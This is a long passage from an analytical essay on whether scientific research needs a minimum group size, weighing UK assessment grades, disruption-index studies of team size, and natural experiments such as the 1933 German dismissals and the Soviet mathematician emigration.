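The model assumes that average individual strength is the same in small and large groups. If large groups have better members, quality will rise with size even if the members never interact, and the whole rise will appear in the model as an effect of interaction.

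University Alliance's *Funding research excellence* (2011) proposes how quality could drive size. Analysts at Evidence, a Thomson Reuters business, examined eight subjects from the 2008 exercise and found that small units ranged from poor to excellent, while large units were seldom poor. They suggested that excellent small units win money and grow, while poor large ones lose money and shrink. University Alliance represented 23 universities and opposed concentrating funds in the largest units. Its foreword says the report "demonstrates conclusively" that quality drives size, but the analysts call this a hypothesis. Grades from one year cannot show which units had grown.

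Kenna and Berche accept that good groups attract money and talent, but consider this a secondary effect. If it were the main one, they argue, good groups would keep growing and improving until they approached the maximum score of 100, and there would be no breakpoint. In most subjects, however, the best groups reached only about half the maximum.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a process in which good groups grow could produce a curve that rises and then flattens. Universities have limited budgets and there are only so many outstanding researchers to hire, so a department that has already recruited the best people available can keep growing without getting better. The highest score a group can reach in practice also depends on how strict the panel is, as Kenna and Berche's own comparison of computer science with biology suggests, so there is no reason to expect even superb groups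 to score near 100.

Research on the most successful departments fits this explanation, although it does not test it directly. *Characteristics of high-performing research units* (Manville, Hinrichs and colleagues, 2015) examined the top 1.5 per cent of entries in the next national assessment, in 2014. These departments concentrated on recruiting and keeping the best people. They also had more professors and more research income per person than average. Such advantages could raise quality whether or not colleagues help one another.

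Panels may also have favoured large groups. In 2008, research environment and esteem made up 30 per cent of the grade in mathematics, and a large group can more easily point to seminars, research students and visitors. *Determinants of quality of research environment* (Pinar and Unlu, 2020) found signs of a halo effect in the 2014 environment grades. In some subjects, members of the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, scored higher if they had someone on the panel, even after allowing for measured differences between departments. Larger units also received significantly higher environment grades in 28 of 36 subjects, according to a summary in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025).

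Kenna and Berche reply that breakpoints also appear in European languages, archaeology, and philosophy and theology, whose panels are unlikely to share the traditions or bias of those in the natural sciences. But every panel graded the research environment, so a shared bias is quite possible. It would still be hard to explain the whole pattern by such a bias. In applied mathematics, expected quality rises by 22.5 points between a group of five and a group of twenty. For environment and esteem alone to produce that rise, their scores would have to increase by 75 points out of 100.

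Natural experiments are a better way to find out whether colleagues improve one another's work, because they change a group's size for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### What citation counts show

If the panels favoured large groups, a measure that does not come from panels should show a weaker effect of size. University Alliance found no significant overall relation between a unit's size and either how often its papers were cited or how many it published per person. Citations rose with size in allied health professions, but the largest units did no better than medium-sized ones.

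Research outside Britain has reached similar conclusions. *Exploring size and agglomeration effects on public research productivity* (Bonaccorsi and Daraio, 2005) found no evidence of benefits from size or geographical concentration at Italy's National Research Council or the French medical research institute INSERM. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2012) found that productivity neither rose nor fell with size at 77 Italian universities. The study measured each of 183 scientific fields separately so that differences between fields would not distort the result.

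Berche and colleagues acknowledge that citation studies have found no critical mass, but argue that citations are a poor guide to quality. In physics, the correlation between citations and panel scores was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was no higher than 0.60 in any of the seven subjects they compared. The weak correlation shows that the two measures disagree, but not which is wrong. A panel may recognise deep work that few people cite, or it may be swayed by a department's fame.

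An earlier analysis by experts at the University of Leeds comes closest to comparing theoretical and experimental fields. According to University Alliance's *Selectivity not concentration has driven excellence* (2009), the analysis found that high impact went with high volume in clinical sciences. In engineering and the social sciences, larger units had more impact, but small ones could also be effective. Mathematics, the arts and the humanities showed no clear pattern, and a lone researcher could produce excellent work. The same summary says the analysis could not identify a threshold even in the sciences where volume and quality went together.

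The Leeds analysis matches Kenna and Berche's findings on pure mathematics but contradicts their findings on the humanities. In Kenna and Berche's data, size accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in English, one of the strongest relations in any subject. Humanities scholars publish many books, which citation databases cover badly, so panels may have recognised quality that citations missed. But prestigious universities tend to have large English departments, and the panels knew which university they were grading, so prestige may have influenced the grades.

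### The assessments of 2014 and 2021

Researchers cannot cleanly repeat the 2008 test with later assessments. Kelly explains in *The end of the line?* that the 2014 exercise, renamed the Research Excellence Framework, merged pure mathematics, applied mathematics and statistics into one subject. This removed the most useful comparison between kinds of theory. Universities also became much more selective about whom they entered. In education, they submitted 1,446 of 4,281 eligible staff, so the number of staff a university entered was often a poor guide to how many colleagues they had.

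In *Two cultures*, Kenna (2020) nevertheless plotted the 2014 scores of 53 mathematical sciences groups against their size. Larger groups again tended to do better, but this time Kenna drew a smooth S-shaped curve instead of two lines with a breakpoint. The result supports a relation between size and quality but adds no evidence for a sharp break.

Kenna's own department at Coventry entered seven applied mathematicians in 2008 and scored below average. The university then accepted the case for critical mass and hired more. In 2014, 87 per cent of the department's papers received one of the top two grades, which placed it 12th of the 53. The improvement followed growth, as the model would predict. But Coventry entered only nine researchers, while more than 15 contributed to its mathematical research, so careful selection may have helped as much as hiring did.

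The 2021 exercise required universities to enter all staff with significant responsibility for research, which should have made the size of an entry more informative. But universities could still move people to teaching-only contracts, and they had reasons to prefer certain sizes, since groups of fewer than 20 people had to provide only two case studies of the effects of their research outside universities, while larger groups needed more. Kerridge, in *Peaks in submission sizes suggest rule changes did not stop institutional gaming*, found that in 2014 entries just below such thresholds were ten times as common as those just above, and that entries still clustered below the thresholds in 2021.

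The smallest groups are the hardest to study. In 2014, the funding council withheld the grades of any group with fewer than four people. Without those grades, it is hard to tell whether one or two theorists can do as well as a larger department.

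## Publication records: team size, field size and informal help

Research assessments contain little evidence about one or two theorists working alone, but publication databases contain millions of papers with one or two authors. These records describe teams of coauthors rather than research groups. Papers by larger teams receive more citations on average, but a citation count does not distinguish a paper that opens up a subject from one that completes it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed the disruption index to make that distinction, originally for patents.

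### How the disruption index works

The index sorts later papers into three kinds. For a given paper, let *A* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references. Let *B* be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The disruption index is

*D* = (*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B* + *R*).

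The disruption index runs from −1 to 1. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without its predecessors, apparently because they no longer need them. It counts as developing if they usually cite it together with its predecessors.

Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 70 of them without citing any of its references, and another 100 cite only the references. Then *D* = (70 − 30)/(70 + 30 + 100) = 0.20. Now suppose the paper's reference list had included one more well-known work. If ten of the 70 papers also cite that work, and 200 papers not already counted cite that work but not the paper, then *D* = (60 − 40)/(60 + 40 + 300) = 0.05. The score falls by three quarters even though the research is the same. Much of the dispute about team size concerns this effect.

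*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) illustrates the index with two physics papers that had received similar numbers of citations. The first, from 1987, introduced a theoretical model called self-organized criticality. It scores 0.86 because later papers mostly cite it alone. The second, from 1995, reported an experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted decades earlier. It scores −0.58 because later papers nearly always cite it with its predecessors. The experiment won one of its authors a Nobel Prize, so a negative score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

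### The case for small teams

Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. In all three, disruption fell as teams grew. The most disruptive 5 per cent of papers included 8.6 per cent of single-author papers and 1.4 per cent of ten-author papers. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most cited 5 per cent.

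The same researchers wrote less disruptive papers when they worked in larger teams, so the pattern does not merely reflect who prefers to work alone. Small teams drew more on old and unpopular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results. Larger teams wrote less disruptive papers in about 90 per cent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the database leaves out.

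If these results are right, disruptive work has no minimum team size, because papers with a single author are the most disruptive. But small size does not seem to be enough. Among papers that acknowledged money from several large government agencies, Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Funders may choose safe projects, or applicants may propose them. Either explanation would suggest that freedom to pursue an odd idea matters more than the number of authors.

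### Theoretical articles on their own

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell with team size in both theoretical and empirical papers. They studied 4,258 papers posted between 1992 and 2003 on an online archive used mainly by physicists and mathematicians. They assumed that empirical papers tend to contain more figures, so they treated the 1,502 papers without figures as theoretical and the 2,756 with figures as empirical. Because disruption fell in both sets, a difference in how much theory small and large teams do cannot explain most of the pattern.

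This is the most direct comparison of theory and experiment in the dispute, and it gives no sign that theorists need co-authors to do disruptive work. The empirical papers followed the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't support a contrast between theory and experiment either. If only experimenters needed a minimum team, disruption among the papers with figures should have risen with team size at first.

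Figures are a crude way to recognise theory, though. A theorist may plot the solution of an equation or draw a diagram, which would put the paper in the empirical set. Theorists seldom write in large teams, so probably few of the 1,502 papers have many authors. The comparison also did not control for the length of reference lists, and this omission later became the main objection to the whole finding.

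The words "theory", "model" and "hypothesis" are more common in the titles of developing papers, while "technique", "device" and "tool" are more common in the titles of disruptive ones. This does not fit the idea that theorists produce most conceptual breaks. But "theory" also appears in the titles of papers that apply or test someone else's theory, so it is a poor guide to who introduced a new concept.

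### Reference lists and citation windows

The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025). Longer lists increase the number of papers that cite one of an article's references but not the article itself, which pulls its disruption index towards zero. Teams have grown over the same decades, and larger teams tend to write longer papers with more references. Differences in the index between small and large teams could therefore be partly due to the length of their reference lists.

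Petersen and colleagues tested the effect of reference lists on articles in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which let authors choose a longer, online-only format between 2011 and 2015. Articles in that format averaged 57 references, compared with 41 in the standard format, but had similar numbers of authors and citations. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference.

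They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for journal, year, citations and references. Disruption now rose with team size, but the difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was only 9 per cent of a standard deviation, which they regard as too small to matter for policy. They explain that the original effect looked so large because Wu and colleagues had mostly reported percentiles. Nearly all papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past many others.

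Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the new result came from counting citations for only five years. They reproduced the positive effect of team size with a five-year window, then applied the same model to papers with up to 25 years of citations. The effect turned negative at about ten years. It also changed sign when they measured the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over a short and a long period, so a change in the papers themselves cannot be the reason. They attribute the reversal to readers taking longer to find small teams' work. They list the 1,502 theoretical articles among their earlier checks but add nothing new about them.

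Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, reproduced both results on the same 108,322 papers. They ran 320 analyses, covering every combination of the two sides' choices and five versions of the index. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 analyses and significantly more disruptive in 38. The results depended heavily on the version of the index and on whether the analysis compared papers by the same researcher.

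Leibel and Bornmann then argued that only 60 of the analyses were sound. These compared papers by the same researcher, allowed for citation counts and followed citations for at least ten years. In 58 of them, larger teams were significantly less disruptive. But the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. The difference between a typical researcher and one at the threshold of the most disruptive tenth was 30 per cent of one, so differences between researchers seem to matter far more than team size. About four fifths of the papers were in biology or medicine, so the figures may not apply to theoretical fields.

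### The exchange of October 2026

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) analysed 47 million publications and reversed the original conclusion. The average disruption score drops steeply as reference lists lengthen to about 30 items, then levels off near zero. When Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, which removes any real information about disruption, about 85 per cent of the drop remained, so most of it must come from the way the index works.

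To remove the effect, Huang and Xie deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or for thirty. This answers the objection about short citation windows, but the deletions themselves could produce some of the rise. A paper that keeps ten of its 30 references has only a one-in-three chance of keeping the predecessor that later papers most often cite alongside it, and losing that predecessor makes it look more disruptive. Larger teams' papers lose the most references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references raises scores and changes which predecessors remain, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index rather than a measurement of cause and effect.

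They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it rises in all four broad areas of science. The new index identifies celebrated work much better than the original. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper outscores an ordinary one 98 per cent of the time on the new index, compared with 73 per cent on the original. For *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the figures are 95 and 26 per cent.

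Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, responded with the example of a 1995 experiment that extended another team's success with Bose–Einstein condensation from rubidium to sodium atoms. The experiment scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper alone, as one would expect of developing work, but 0.89 and 0.96 against two earlier papers on trapping atoms. The new index gives each reference equal weight, and the resulting average of 0.61 makes the experiment look disruptive, whereas the original index gives −0.55.

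The problem follows from the arithmetic. Suppose *N* later papers cite the paper in question, *a* of them also cite a particular reference, and *b* others cite only the reference. The score against that reference is

*d* = (*N* − 2*a*)/(*N* + *b*).

A paper's score against a reference is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the paper also cite the reference. An obscure reference has too few citations for that. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, the score against that reference is at least 0.8, however heavily the paper depended on it.

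A heavily cited paper therefore gets a high score from most of its references almost automatically. Prize-winning papers and papers by larger teams receive many citations, so both of Huang and Xie's main results for the new index could partly reflect citation counts instead of disruption. Lin and colleagues found that 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers scored below zero on the original index, and that 106 of these scored above zero on the new one. If that is a fair sample of major discoveries, the new index can hardly identify developing work.

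Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40), drawn from 9.4 million journal articles. Teams were more likely than single authors to write strongly developing papers, and the difference was greatest for teams of ten or more. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. It does not show that single authors write more of the most disruptive papers, because the comparison covers only the developing end of the scale. The two sides also disagree about whether the original index is related to the length of reference lists. Lin and colleagues found no consistent relation.

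Huang and Xie give good reason to distrust the original comparison of small and large teams, but Lin and colleagues' case against the new index is equally good, so whether disruption rises or falls with team size remains unsettled. But neither index supports a critical mass for teams. The original index ranks single authors highest, and even the new one, which is more favourable to large teams, shows only a gradual rise with team size.

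### Papers that nobody cites

The index cannot measure uncited papers, and single authors write a disproportionate share of them. In Huang and Xie's data, 39 per cent of single-author papers had never been cited, compared with 25 per cent of two-author papers and 14.5 per cent of papers by ten or more authors. Some of the uncited papers are probably editorials and comments, but the difference is large enough to affect the interpretation of the earlier results.

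If the same shares applied to the papers Wu and colleagues studied, 61 of every 100 single-author papers would have received a citation. About 5.2 of every 100 single-author papers would rank among the most disruptive, compared with about 1.2 of every 100 ten-author papers. Single authors would still lead, but by a little over four to one instead of about six to one.

A lone author thus seems more likely to write something that nobody takes up. This may be because co-authors improve a paper or screen out weak ideas, or because they tell their own colleagues about it and cite it in their later work. The figures can't be used to separate these explanations, though they fit the possibility that a person can have a new idea alone but needs help to get others to use it.

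### How many authors had the idea

The number of authors is a poor measure of how many people conceived a project. A 2012 article on how a wandering spider finds its way home has three authors, but according to its contribution statement, only one of them conceived, designed and performed the experiments. In *Do more heads imply better performance?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed the contribution statements that PLOS journals require, using 141,550 articles published between 2007 and 2015. On average, 54 per cent of a paper's authors had helped to conceive and design the experiments.

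Papers tended to be less disruptive when a larger share of their authors had helped to conceive the work. Zhao and colleagues matched papers on team size, field, year, number of references and several other features. Papers where more than 80 per cent of the authors had helped to conceive the work ranked about five percentiles lower in disruption than papers where at most 20 per cent had. Citations rose with the share until it reached about 70 per cent, then fell.

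This is some evidence that early discussion pulls a new concept back towards familiar ones. Because the matched papers had equally large teams, the result concerns who shaped the idea, not how many people did the work. But the difference is modest, and it depends on the original disruption index, which has several problems. The unusual idea may also come first and lead the team to leave the thinking to the person who had it.

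The result is also hard to apply to theory. Most of the papers are biomedical, and fewer than 2 per cent are in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues excluded single-author papers, so they could not compare people working alone with pairs. The statements also do not record conversations with people outside the team.

### The size of a field

A field's size may affect new ideas separately from team size, since small teams can work in very large fields. Chu and Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), examined 1.8 billion citations among papers in 241 subjects. When a subject published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers already well known, and the list of the most cited papers changed more slowly. New papers were less disruptive and less likely ever to become highly cited, and those that did become highly cited seldom got there by gradually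 gaining readers.

Chu and Evans argue that large fields progress slowly because so many papers are published that readers fall back on the classics. Only part of their evidence depends on the disruption index, since citation counts alone show the slow turnover of the most-cited papers. But slow turnover does not necessarily mean slow progress, since researchers may keep citing a classic because it is right or because it describes a method they all use.

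Their finding concerns a possible upper limit on useful size, not a minimum. In a field of thirty people, everyone can read every paper, so a new idea is less likely to be lost among thousands of others. It may still not be judged fairly, because thirty people who learned from the same teacher may also share a canon.

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, asked how output changes as researchers join a young field. They modelled the spread of a field much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease, and related the number of new papers to the number of new authors through a power law:

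new papers = *c* × (new authors)^*β*.

Doubling the number of new authors doubles the number of new papers if *β* is 1, multiplies it by 2.3 if *β* is 1.2 (increasing returns), and multiplies it by only 1.7 if *β* is 0.8 (diminishing returns). The fields studied included theoretical ones, such as cosmological inflation, and laboratory ones, such as research on prions. Some fields showed increasing returns and others showed diminishing returns.

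The exponents do not compare theory with experiment fairly, because author lists may lengthen at different rates in the two. Suppose a laboratory field doubles its number of authors while its typical paper goes from four authors to five. If everyone still takes part in as many papers as before, the number of papers rises by only 60 per cent, and *β* is about 0.7. A theoretical field that also doubled but kept two authors per paper would have a *β* of 1, although its members would be no more productive. A power law also has no particular size at which output jumps, so even an accurate exponent would measure only how returns rise or fall with size and could not reveal a critical mass.

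### Help that author lists leave out

Author lists are least informative about the colleagues a theorist is most likely to need, those who discuss and criticize ideas. Laband and Tollison (2000), in *Intellectual Collaboration*, compared co-authorship with informal collaboration, meaning the comments for which authors thank colleagues. Biologists relied more on co-authorship and economists more on comments. A database that records only authors would therefore understate how much the economists collaborated.

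This suggests that collaboration takes different forms in different subjects, but it does not establish how much help theorists get, because economics is not purely theoretical. The PLOS contribution statements that Zhao and colleagues used include a category for supplying reagents, materials or analysis tools, so a biologist can become an author by providing these. A mathematician who finds a gap in a colleague's proof may receive only a line of thanks, even if the published theorem would otherwise have been false. Part of the difference in team size between theory and experiment may therefore reflect how researchers award credit rather than how many people they need.

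Acknowledgements are imperfect evidence too. Authors may thank a famous colleague for a brief remark to impress an editor, and forget a student whose question changed the argument. Referees are often anonymous, so authors cannot name them. Authors also don't usually thank the seminar audiences whose questions shaped earlier drafts, or the teachers who passed on the unwritten knowledge that Thurston considered important in mathematics.

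A single-author paper therefore shows that one person took responsibility for the work, but that person may have discussed the idea with others while forming it or received criticism before publishing it. This applies even to the famous solo discoveries. The author may also have learned from colleagues while writing other papers with them. Even a complete record of who helped would not show whether the author could have managed without them. To find that out, researchers have to observe what happens when scientists lose a colleague, as Oettl did by following scientists whose unusually helpful co-authors had died.

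## Natural experiments: what happened when colleagues disappeared

Natural experiments avoid two problems with comparing strong and weak departments: good researchers gather in the same places, and a new laboratory may raise everyone's output at once. The outside events economists have used are mostly dismissals, deaths, wars and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The usual method compares changes in output instead of levels. Suppose researchers in departments that lost colleagues went from 0.60 papers a year to 0.50, while researchers in departments that lost nobody went from 0.45 to 0.40. Output fell by 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the losses account for the 0.05 difference. This holds even though the affected departments published more to begin with. The method fails if output was already changing at different rates in the two groups before the event, or if the event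 also harmed the comparison departments.

### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. About 15 per cent of university researchers lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) uses records from 1925 to 1938 to follow the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed at Germany's 33 universities. It compares those whose departments lost colleagues with those whose departments lost nobody.

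The losses were uneven. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 9 of its 21 physicists, but none of its 17 chemists. Many posts stayed empty for years, partly because the states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of a dismissed professor's pension. The people who left were also unusually good. They made up 18 per cent of the mathematicians, but their pre-1933 papers account for 47 per cent of the citations. In physics the figures were 14 and 39 per cent.

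If researchers depend on colleagues in their own department, those who stayed in the affected departments should have started to publish less than those elsewhere. Waldinger found no convincing sign of this in any of the three subjects. When he reran the analysis as if the dismissals had happened in 1930, the two sets of departments showed no difference in trend, which suggests the comparison is fair. In the journal version of the study, *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) concludes that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the output of their local colleagues.

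Experimenters who stayed might have taken over the laboratories of those who left, which could have hidden any harm from losing colleagues. But mathematicians and theoretical physicists had no laboratories to inherit, and Waldinger found no effect on them either, although the estimate for theoretical physicists is less precise. He also found no effect when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, of whom a department had 3.5 on average.

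Waldinger's explanation is that established German scientists did not rely on colleagues in their own departments. They often moved between universities, met at conferences and wrote to one another. When Niels Bohr lectured on theoretical physics in Göttingen for two weeks in 1922, the audience included theorists from Munich, Frankfurt and Leiden.

The physics results have a serious gap, however. The 2009 analysis leaves out *Zeitschrift für Physik*, because the publication database had no articles from it after 1927. The journal was one of the world's central physics journals, and Heisenberg published the uncertainty principle in it. The results would not show a fall in the papers that theoretical physicists sent there.

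### How small an effect the dismissals rule out

Waldinger estimated the effect of colleagues' quality separately from the effect of their number. In physics, the evidence that quality has little effect is strong. If an average department lost an average Nobel laureate, the fall in the quality of colleagues would reduce each remaining physicist's output by at most 0.0017 papers a year, out of an average of about half a paper. In chemistry the upper limit is 0.05 papers out of 1.69. For mathematicians who lost one of the top 20 researchers in their subject, the upper limit is 0.054 papers out of 0.33, or 16 per cent of average output, so the data don't rule out an appreciable loss.

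Critical mass concerns the number of colleagues, and the estimates of the effect of numbers are less reassuring. The table shows how much each remaining researcher's output changed for every colleague the department lost, holding the quality of colleagues constant. It gives Waldinger's estimates as percentages of average output, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Subject | Researchers in 1933 | Dismissed in 1933–34 | Average papers a year | Change per colleague lost | Range |
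|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 287 | 39 | 0.47 | −5% | −13% to +3% |
| Chemistry | 466 | 61 | 1.69 | −1% | −2% to 0% |
| Mathematics | 224 | 41 | 0.33 | −6% | −15% to +4% |

Chemists who lost a colleague published at most about 2 per cent less. For mathematicians, the loss could be anywhere from zero to 15 per cent. Weighting papers by citations puts the best estimate for mathematicians at almost exactly zero but widens the range. The dismissals are therefore better evidence against local critical mass in a laboratory subject than in a theoretical one, though people tend to use them the other way round.

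These results do not refute Kenna and Berche's model either. An average mathematics department had about seven members in 1933. According to the lines Kenna and Berche fitted to the British grades, losing one member of a group of seven lowers its expected quality by 11 per cent in applied mathematics and by less than 2 per cent in pure mathematics. Both figures lie within Waldinger's range, though they are based on panels' grades and his range is based on counts of papers.

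The estimates also assume that each lost colleague matters equally. If there were a true threshold, losing a colleague would have little effect in most departments but a severe effect in the few that fell below it. Some mathematics departments did become very small, with Breslau going from six mathematicians to three, and Kiel and Königsberg from five to three. Waldinger checked for uneven effects by dividing scientists by ability, not departments by how many people remained, so the average could hide a sharp drop in two or three tiny departments.

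### Co-authors and students

Losing a co-author did more harm than losing a local colleague. In the 2009 version, Waldinger looked at researchers who had written a paper with a dismissed scientist in the previous five years, usually someone at another university. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced their citation-weighted output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. The drop was larger if the co-author was better. Researchers whose last joint paper was from before 1929 showed no measurable drop.

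Part of such a fall is arithmetic, because co-authors each get credit for a joint paper. Waldinger therefore removed all papers written with the dismissed co-author and examined the rest. These declined too, so researchers did not make up for a lost partner by writing more alone or with others. Co-authors apparently help with work that does not carry their names.

Physicists lost nearly as much as chemists, although physicists co-wrote only a third of their papers and chemists three quarters. But the physicists included experimenters as well as theorists. Waldinger could not estimate the effect in mathematics, because only one mathematician who stayed in Germany had lost a recent co-author. Mathematicians wrote 89 per cent of their papers alone. Someone who had spent years discussing proofs with them by letter would not count as a co-author, so the study can't measure the effect of losing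 such a colleague.

Doctoral students in mathematics did suffer from losses in their own department. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the same dismissals to study how faculty quality affected students' later careers. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's probability of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points.

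These are large effects in a subject without laboratories. Established professors had correspondents all over the country, but students relied mainly on the professors in their own department. A department that loses its best mathematicians may therefore keep publishing as much per person while training fewer successors, which in the branching model makes a line of research more likely to die out.

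### People and buildings

Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War, which allowed Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, to compare the effects of losing colleagues and losing facilities. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists reduced its output by an estimated 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The dismissal of star scientists caused much larger reductions.

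The large effect of losing people is consistent with the earlier finding about those who stayed. A department's output includes the papers that the dismissed scientists would have written, so it falls even if everyone else works as before. If one of ten members writes a third of the papers that matter, the department loses a third of that output when that person is dismissed. The loss of scientists had a more lasting effect than damage to laboratories because a state can rebuild a laboratory, but most of the dismissed scientists had gone abroad.

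The bombing results are only limited evidence against the view that equipment gives experimental groups their minimum size, because they concern partial destruction. A laboratory that loses a tenth of its floor space can move its instruments into the rest, but one that loses its only indispensable instrument has to stop. The results also average over science departments, combining chemists' laboratories with mathematicians' offices, which are much easier to replace. Physicists of the 1940s seldom needed anything like a modern particle accelerator, so present-day experimenters may depend more heavily on their facilities.

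Evidence on the arrival of stars agrees with the evidence on departures. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, studied evolutionary biology departments that hired a star and found no overall rise in the output of the people already there, though a good appointment can still improve the department as a whole.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

For most of the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from the West. They were very strong in some areas and much less prominent in others. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them emigrated and their earlier work became much easier to obtain. Because their work didn't depend on laboratory equipment, this is the best natural experiment on theorists, and economists have used it in three ways.

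In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet research to those whose research did not. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians had moved abroad, about 30 per cent of them to the United States, according to the 2012 summary by NBER, an American economic research organisation. Many of these emigrants were renowned. If theorists mostly gain from having more people who understand their work, the Americans in the overlapping areas should have done better.

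After Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States, the output of American mathematicians whose research overlapped with theirs fell relative to that of other American mathematicians. More of the affected Americans moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing regularly. They also became less likely to write exceptionally successful papers, which Borjas and Doran call "home runs". The Soviet arrivals' work made up for the decline in American output, but the two economists found no evidence that it greatly increased the total.

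Competition explains this better than any harm from conversation. Universities did not create a new post for every able immigrant, and journals had limited space. If journals in an area print 1,000 papers a year and newcomers write 100 of them, everyone else can publish only 900, however much they learn from the newcomers. Limited space also means that mathematics may have advanced even though the number of papers stayed roughly constant, because better papers may have replaced weaker ones.

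American mathematics was already a large field, and making a large field larger does not necessarily make each member more productive. The American case is evidence against returns that rise steadily with size, but it does not show what happens in a field of ten. A tenth theorist also competes with the other nine for posts, but may be the only person able to check their proofs.

*Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) examines the mathematicians who stayed behind when nearly 10 per cent of Soviet mathematicians left. They lost three kinds of peer in very different proportions: people with the same research interests, people at the same institution, and coauthors. Comparing mathematicians who lost many of one kind with those who lost few makes it possible to separate the effects.

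Those who remained benefited when people in their specialty left, presumably because they had fewer rivals for the same posts, journal pages and problems, but they were hurt when high-quality collaborators left. The second result provides the evidence on mathematical co-authors that the German dismissals could not. Together, the results also explain how studies of "peers" can reach opposite conclusions. One person may be both a rival and a collaborator, and a study that groups all peers together measures only the difference between the two effects.

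A column on VoxEU, an economic policy website, suggested that policy should therefore concentrate on collaboration, but this goes further than the evidence. Mathematicians choose their co-authors, often after years of getting to know each other's work, so the harm from losing one indicates the value of a well-chosen partner, and an assigned partner might contribute very little.

The third use of the Soviet collapse was to test Jones's argument that a growing burden of knowledge makes researchers more dependent on collaborators. In *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) compared areas of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work had been strongest with areas where it had been weak. Western mathematicians in the strong Soviet areas suddenly had much more to learn. Teams grew in all areas after 1990, but they grew more in those where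 Soviet work had been strongest. E-mail and cheaper travel can hardly explain the difference, because mathematicians in every area had access to them.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), adds that mathematicians in these areas increased their citations to older Soviet work by more than others did, as they would if they were absorbing that work and needed help. But the emigrants worked in the same areas, so Western mathematicians there also had more people to write with, and some may have sought partners because jobs had become scarcer. Even if Jones is right, the change is modest in absolute terms, since needing one coauthor is much less than needing a department.

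### The deaths of life scientists

For comparison with an experimental field, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. It compared their co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After the deaths, the first group's quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

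Co-authors who worked on closely related questions suffered most, while working in the same place or being personally close mattered less. Azoulay and colleagues describe the circle affected by a death as an "invisible college", a group linked by subject rather than location. In the Soviet case, losing people in the same specialty was a benefit, but everyone in the American sample had written papers with the person who died. Similar interests seem to make collaborators more valuable to each other but increase rivalry between researchers who don't work together.

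A loss of 5 to 8 per cent is smaller than the 13 per cent in German physics. If experimenters needed colleagues more than theorists do, we would expect the opposite. But the comparison is loose. A leading American biologist has many co-authors, most of whom can turn to someone else, whereas a German physicist in 1933 might have had one or two and could lose them in the same month as several friends. Given these differences, the figures can't overturn the usual view that experimenters need colleagues more, though they don't support it.

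Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured how helpful immunologists were by counting how often other scientists thanked them in papers, then followed the co-authors of 149 scientists who died. When a very helpful scientist died, co-authors published as many papers as before, but of lower quality. The death of a productive scientist who had not been helpful made no difference to co-authors.

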